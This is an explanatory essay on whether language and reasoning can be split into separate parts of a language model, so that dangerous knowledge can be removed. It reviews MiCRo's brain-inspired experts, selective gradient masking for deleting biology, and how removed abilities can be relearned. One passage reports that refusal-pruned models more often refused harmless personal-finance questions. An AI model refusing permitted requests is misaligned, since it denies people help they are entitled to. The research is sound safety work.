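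Both results come from the people who designed the methods and mostly concern knowledge, not skills such as programming. Tests by other groups, using many kinds of attack, would be more convincing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) offers a template for such tests. It tests 65 models and eight unlearning methods against 11 kinds of attack, six of which tamper with the model itself instead of only changing the prompt.

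### What a split between language and reasoning would add

If a model's language neurons were largely separate, a developer could exempt them from pruning and lower the risk of garbled writing. This would also make tests of the removal more informative, because a model that writes clear English but gets chemistry questions wrong is better evidence of a lost ability than one that writes nonsense.

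Splitting language from reasoning wouldn't help with the harder problem of separating a dangerous use of reasoning from a harmless one. In the propane example, the split separates reading and writing from the other three requirements, but the developer needs to separate the chemical facts from the algebra. Even a split between kinds of reasoning may not be clean enough, since blocking the mathematics experts in Command A+ also lowered its general reasoning score.

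Separating specialist knowledge from a model's other abilities would be more useful, but Orgad and colleagues had little success with that. Their pruning method worked on harmful responses but not on factual knowledge, which they tested as a control.

They did find a double dissociation between producing harmful responses and refusing harmful requests. Pruning the weights for either one left the other largely intact. Pruned models could also still explain why a request was harmful. Safety training seems to make harmful responses easier to separate from a model's harmless abilities. That separation was much clearer in models that had received such training, and it developed gradually over the training of OLMo 3. So training can create a useful separation unrelated to the one between language and reasoning. The separation wasn't complete, since the pruned models also refused harmless questions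 about personal finance more often.

A clean split between language and reasoning wouldn't stop a removed ability from coming back. It might even speed up relearning, because a model that loses chemistry but keeps English and algebra still has most of what it needs to learn chemistry from a textbook. This would be true even if the developer had erased every chemical fact or had left chemistry out of the training data.

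## Training language and reasoning into separate components

Developers can decide before training which parts of a model should handle language and which should handle reasoning, then train the model to follow that division. They can test whether this worked by deleting one set of parts. For example, if every layer has a block meant for logic, deleting those blocks should hurt arithmetic but not grammar. Developers can repeat the test on the next model without searching for the blocks, whereas if language and reasoning separate on their own, developers have to find the boundary after training in every new model.

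Researchers have tried to separate broad abilities, such as logic and social reasoning, by building distinct parts into a model and sending each token to one of them. They have also tried to separate narrower knowledge, such as biology, by restricting which weights a piece of text can change during training.

### Four experts in every layer

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called MiCRo. Each of its layers contains four experts, modelled on four networks in the human brain. *The LLM Language Network* was written by four members of the same team. Badr AlKhamissi, who led the work on MiCRo, told his university, EPFL, that the brain's division of labour is less clear in current language models.

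| Expert | Brain network it imitates | Material that trains it first |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | Sentences about language in the other three experts' material |
| Logic | Multiple demand network | Mathematics, formal logic, physics |
| Social | Theory-of-mind network | Irony, indirect speech, emotions, beliefs about beliefs |
| World | Default mode network, active in rest, memory and imagination | Biology, chemistry, space and time, cause and effect |

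The researchers started from ordinary pretrained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of each layer's entire transformer block, including its attention heads. At every layer, a router picks one copy, or expert, for each token, so a token can go to the language expert in layer 2 and the logic expert in layer 10. The computation per token stays close to the original model's, although the layers hold about four times as many weights.

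The experts can still exchange information. When the logic expert processes a token, its attention heads can attend to all earlier tokens, including those other experts processed. All four experts also write to the same residual stream.

### The three training stages

Four identical copies have no reason to specialize in the intended way, so AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the model in stages:

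1. They trained only the experts, on 3,055 questions with worked answers. OpenAI's o1 model wrote most of the answers, and GPT-4o assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. Every token in a sentence then went to the assigned expert.
2. They froze everything except the routers and trained those on the same examples. The routers had to learn which expert would best predict the next token. At this stage each router blended its top two choices, which worked better than picking one.
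3. They trained the whole model on Tülu-3, a general set of 939,000 instructions and answers. Nothing in this stage forced the experts to stay different.

In the propane problem, for example, GPT-4o might have assigned a sentence about the weight of a carbon atom to the world expert and a sentence solving 2y = 8 to the logic expert. The labels therefore split a single piece of reasoning by the subject of each sentence.

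The division between the experts lasted during stage 3, even though that stage has about 300 times as many examples as the labelled set. In the version built on Llama-3.2-1B, the routers sent the same kinds of token to the same experts at every stage 3 checkpoint the researchers examined.

### Routing, ablation and steering

To test which expert the router sent tokens to, AlKhamissi and colleagues had GPT-5 write questions and answers for each domain. Arithmetic went mostly to the logic expert, and questions about people's feelings went mostly to the social expert. This test isn't very independent, because GPT-5 worked from the same descriptions of the four brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training sentences. A better test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated in an earlier study. The more strongly people thought a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the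 more likely the router was to choose the social expert, with a correlation of 0.7.

In all five models, early layers sent most tokens to the language expert, and later layers sent more of them to the other three. The training didn't require this order, which resembles Han and colleagues' suggestion that a model parses text first and then reasons about it.

The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell sharply without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. Results were more mixed on two broader tests, whose subtasks GPT-4o had sorted into four groups to match the experts. Some groups depended mainly on the matching expert, but others depended on several. In an early version of the study, removing the world expert also lowered performance on the social group of subtasks in one test.

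Removing the language expert caused large drops on most of the benchmarks, including mathematics. Reasoning may need parsed input, or the language expert may do some of the reasoning. The drops could also occur because early layers stop working when most of their tokens go to an expert that rarely handled them in training. None of the four benchmarks is a dedicated grammar test like BLiMP, so the ablations don't establish a double dissociation between language and reasoning. They come closer to showing one between mathematics and social reasoning.

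Removing experts can also steer the model's behaviour. In their examples, the researchers kept only the language expert and one other. With the social expert, MiCRo replied sympathetically to a personal question, and with the logic expert its reply was coherent but colder. These are a few chosen conversations, so they show that steering is possible but not how reliable it is.

### What the division cost

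The next table compares MiCRo with two other models trained on the same data. The ordinary model has no experts, and the unlabelled one has four copies of each block but wasn't trained to make them specialize as intended. The scores are the percentages of correct answers on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (Minerva), general knowledge (MMLU) and mixed reasoning (BBH).

| Starting model | Version | GSM8K | Minerva | MMLU | BBH |
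|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Unlabelled experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unlabelled experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models. This is mostly true of the comparison with unlabelled experts, which suggests that a sensible division is better than an arbitrary one. But the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model beat MiCRo on all four tests, and its 3.2-point lead on general knowledge is far larger than the standard errors of about 0.4. On a set of easy science questions that isn't in the table, the smaller MiCRo scored 59.6% and the ordinary model 64.3%.

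Any loss in performance from separating the components may depend on later training. After a further round of training on people's preferences between answers, the 1-billion-parameter MiCRo averaged 26.8% on the four tests, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary model.

The intact 1-billion-parameter model also solves fewer than 5% of the Minerva problems, so we can't learn much there by removing its logic expert. Its grade-school mathematics score could fall much further.

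### When the localizers disagree with the labels

AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied the three localizers from *The LLM Language Network* to see whether the units each one selected were in the expert with the matching name. They took the most selective 10% of units in the whole model and counted how many belonged to each expert at each layer.

Comparing hard sums with easy ones picked out the logic expert in both Llama models. Comparing sentences with non-words favoured the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind contrast did not clearly pick out the social expert, although it did better in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

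The researchers suggest two explanations for the theory-of-mind result. One is that the theory-of-mind localizer uses far fewer examples than the other two. The other is that a model may need to become reasonably good at theory of mind before a localizer can find the units involved.

Jamaa and colleagues' ablations raise another possibility, that neither this localizer nor the arithmetic one finds the units a model needs. If so, the theory-of-mind localizer's failure in MiCRo is weak evidence against the social expert, and the arithmetic localizer's success is equally weak evidence for the logic expert. MiCRo's own ablations are better evidence for both experts.

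### Separate experts that failed to specialize

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model share attention heads, unlike MiCRo's. When AlKhamissi and colleagues trained this design in the same three stages, the experts specialized as intended in Llama-3.2-1B but not in Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-1.7B. In two smaller SmolLM2 models, the experts specialized partially, but the routers often sent text to the language expert whatever the subject.

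The method therefore worked at 3 billion parameters only when the experts didn't share attention. It may not work on a commercial mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters, since the failures with shared attention came in the larger models tested.

### Restricting what a piece of text can change

The simplest way to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge is data filtering, which means finding the relevant text and leaving it out of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless, and still let some hazardous text through.

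*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) takes a different approach. The model trains on all the text, but the developer chooses which part of the network can learn from each example. During the backward pass, the method multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a number that depends on the example. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. If biology text can change only one region of the network, the developer can delete that region after training.

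Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge they plan to delete. Call these weights θ_F, for "forget", and the rest of the model θ_R, for "retain". The developer sorts the training text into three groups, and each group changes the weights differently. In its simplest form, with loss L and learning rate η, the rule is:

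| Text | Change in θ_F | Change in θ_R |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | −η ∂L/∂θ_F | 0 |
| Unlabelled | −η ∂L/∂θ_F | −η ∂L/∂θ_R |
| Labelled as harmless | 0 | −η ∂L/∂θ_R, with θ_F set to zero during the run |

After training, the developer sets θ_F to zero permanently.

Suppose each group contains a single weight, with θ_F = 1 and θ_R = 2, and a biology passage gives them gradients of 0.3 and 0.5. With η = 0.1, ordinary training would move them to 0.97 and 1.95. Under the masked rule, θ_F still moves to 0.97 but θ_R stays at 2. For a music passage labelled harmless, the model runs with θ_F set to zero, so it has to learn to do without that weight. If θ_R has a gradient of 0.4 in that run, it moves to 1.96. Afterwards, θ_F returns to 0.97.

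Earlier versions of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. Shilov and colleagues give two reasons for blocking them at the weights instead. First, blocking an activation's gradient distorts the updates to every earlier weight that learns through it. Second, biology text could still change the last matrix in an MLP, because that matrix comes after the neurons' activations.

### Spanish text with missing labels

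Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on a model with 64 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They aimed to delete the model's knowledge of Spanish. To simulate a poor classifier, they moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, so training on them could change any weight.

Filtering got worse much faster than masking did as the classifier missed more Spanish. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. At the same level of English, though, the masked model knew less Spanish.

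The researchers also measured how much Spanish leaked into the weights that remain after deletion. They trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the masked model. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. A filter would have to miss no more than about 0.13% of the Spanish to match the masked model's result.

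Unlabelled Spanish leaks so little because the model already handles Spanish partly through θ_F. Once labelled stories have taught θ_F some Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story activates those weights and mostly trains them further. When the researchers measured gradients without masking, relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories changed θ_F much more than English stories did, while both languages produced updates of similar size in θ_R. The researchers think the direction of the updates also matters, but they haven't tested this.

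The leakage figures may be too low. A model can predict Spanish badly because it has lost its knowledge of Spanish, or just because it gives Spanish words very low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues corrected for the second possibility in their other comparisons by training a small adjustment to the output probabilities before measuring the loss, but they didn't do this when they measured leakage.

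Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The reserved part stayed the same size, so it took up a smaller share of the larger models. These results are encouraging, but a 100-billion-parameter model is over 1,500 times larger than the largest one tested.

### Biology in Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier had sorted the articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. This is a more realistic test of missing labels, because an article about medicine or a national park may contain plenty of biology without being labeled as biology.

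They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of performance on general subjects, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model, which had never been trained on those articles.

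General performance fell by as much as it would have with 5–6% less training compute. Both filtered models made better general predictions than a model trained on everything, because they used the same total compute but less of it on biology text. A developer who mainly cares about general quality and trusts the labels might therefore still prefer a filter.

The deletion held up well in a retraining test. The table shows how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on everything. RMU is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model.

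| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model started with slightly worse general predictions, which could have slowed its recovery. The researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general quality. The two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages. Masking therefore looks about as durable as filtering and much more durable than RMU. As with filtering, a user could still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

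Unlike filtering, masking produces two models from one training run. A developer could keep the full version for trusted biologists and release the version with θ_F deleted.

### Has either method isolated reasoning?

Neither experiment isolates reasoning in a large model trained from scratch. MiCRo divides broad abilities among experts, but each expert starts as a copy of a pretrained block that already handled language, logic and everything else. After training, the social expert may still contain much of the arithmetic it began with. Removing the logic expert lowers MiCRo's mathematics score, but the researchers didn't test how quickly the remaining experts could relearn mathematics, which a developer would need to know to remove an ability permanently.

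Gradient masking trains a model from scratch, but the researchers used it only to isolate a language and a school subject. Their larger model is about 100 to 500 times smaller than the models Han and colleagues studied. It was too small for a useful test of dangerous capabilities, so they measured only prediction error. A model might predict biology text badly and still answer some dangerous questions.

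Masking reasoning would be harder than masking biology because reasoning is harder to label. Biology has its own articles and vocabulary, while reasoning occurs in recipes, court judgments and detective novels, often in sentences that also need ordinary grammar and factual knowledge. Gradient routing would let a developer label individual tokens. But text labelled as free of reasoning trains the rest of the model to predict as well as possible with the reasoning part switched off. If some of that text contains an unnoticed inference, learning to make it improves the rest of the model's predictions, so training encourages it.

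Language may also depend on reasoning more than English depends on Spanish. A model can write good English without knowing Spanish, so that training goal is achievable. But it may not be possible to predict the last line of a detective story without reasoning, and training a language component to do it anyway could teach it the reasoning that the developer wanted to put elsewhere.

### Can a label become wrong?

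An expert named "language" can learn to reason. In the third stage, MiCRo is trained only to predict the next token, and the language expert processes most tokens in the early layers, including those in mathematics problems. If the expert can improve a prediction by doing part of a calculation, training will strengthen that ability. The label describes the material the expert received in the first stage, which was a tiny part of its training.

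The stable routing in AlKhamissi and colleagues' checkpoints doesn't rule this out. The same kinds of token kept going to the same experts, but an expert can still change what it computes from them. The localizer results already give some reason for doubt, since in later layers many of the units that respond most selectively to sentences belong to the world expert.

A developer could notice the problem by repeating the ablations throughout training. Suppose a model scores 50% on arithmetic at the start of the third stage and 15% without its logic expert. By the end, it scores 60% intact and 50% without that expert. The routers may still send nearly all the arithmetic to the logic expert, but removing it now lowers the score by 10 points instead of 35, so the other experts must have learned to do most of the model's arithmetic when it is missing.

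This test doesn't show which expert took over. To check whether the language expert did, the developer could remove it from only the later layers, where it handles fewer tokens, and compare the drops in arithmetic and grammar scores. If arithmetic scores dropped more, the label "language" would be misleading in those layers. Removing the expert from every layer wouldn't answer the question, because every score would fall.

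How much a wrong label matters depends on what the developer wants to do. If the goal is to remove Spanish by deleting the weights reserved for it, losing some English stored there is only a small loss, but if Spanish is also stored in the remaining weights, the removal has failed. If the goal is to monitor reasoning, a logic expert that also handles some grammar is still worth watching. The danger is that the language expert also does inference, which a developer who trusts the label won't be monitoring.
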